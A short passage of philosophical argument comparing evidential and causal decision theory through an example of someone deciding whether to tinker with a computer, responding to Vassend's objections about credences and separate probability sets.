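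Deciding to leave the computer alone raises this to 0.9, because she no longer has to worry about breaking it. That seems reasonable, and she still gets the right advice. Vassend thinks this reply has drawbacks. He says her overall credence should plausibly come from how the computer has behaved before, so deciding to leave it alone shouldn't make her more confident.

He also considers letting her use two sets of probabilities, one for the undisturbed computer and one that takes her possible acts into account. He objects that an evidentialist has no reason to keep two sets unless she is thinking about causes. But she needs only one set, because she can get the figure for the undisturbed computer by supposing that she leaves it alone. She could get the 0.9 from records of days when nobody touched the computer and the 0.5 from records of amateur repairs. Under both theories she should leave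 it alone, and with those records she can reach that conclusion by the evidential rule without a causal premise. If she has never seen anyone attempt a repair, she has to work out the effect of interfering from what she knows about how computers work.
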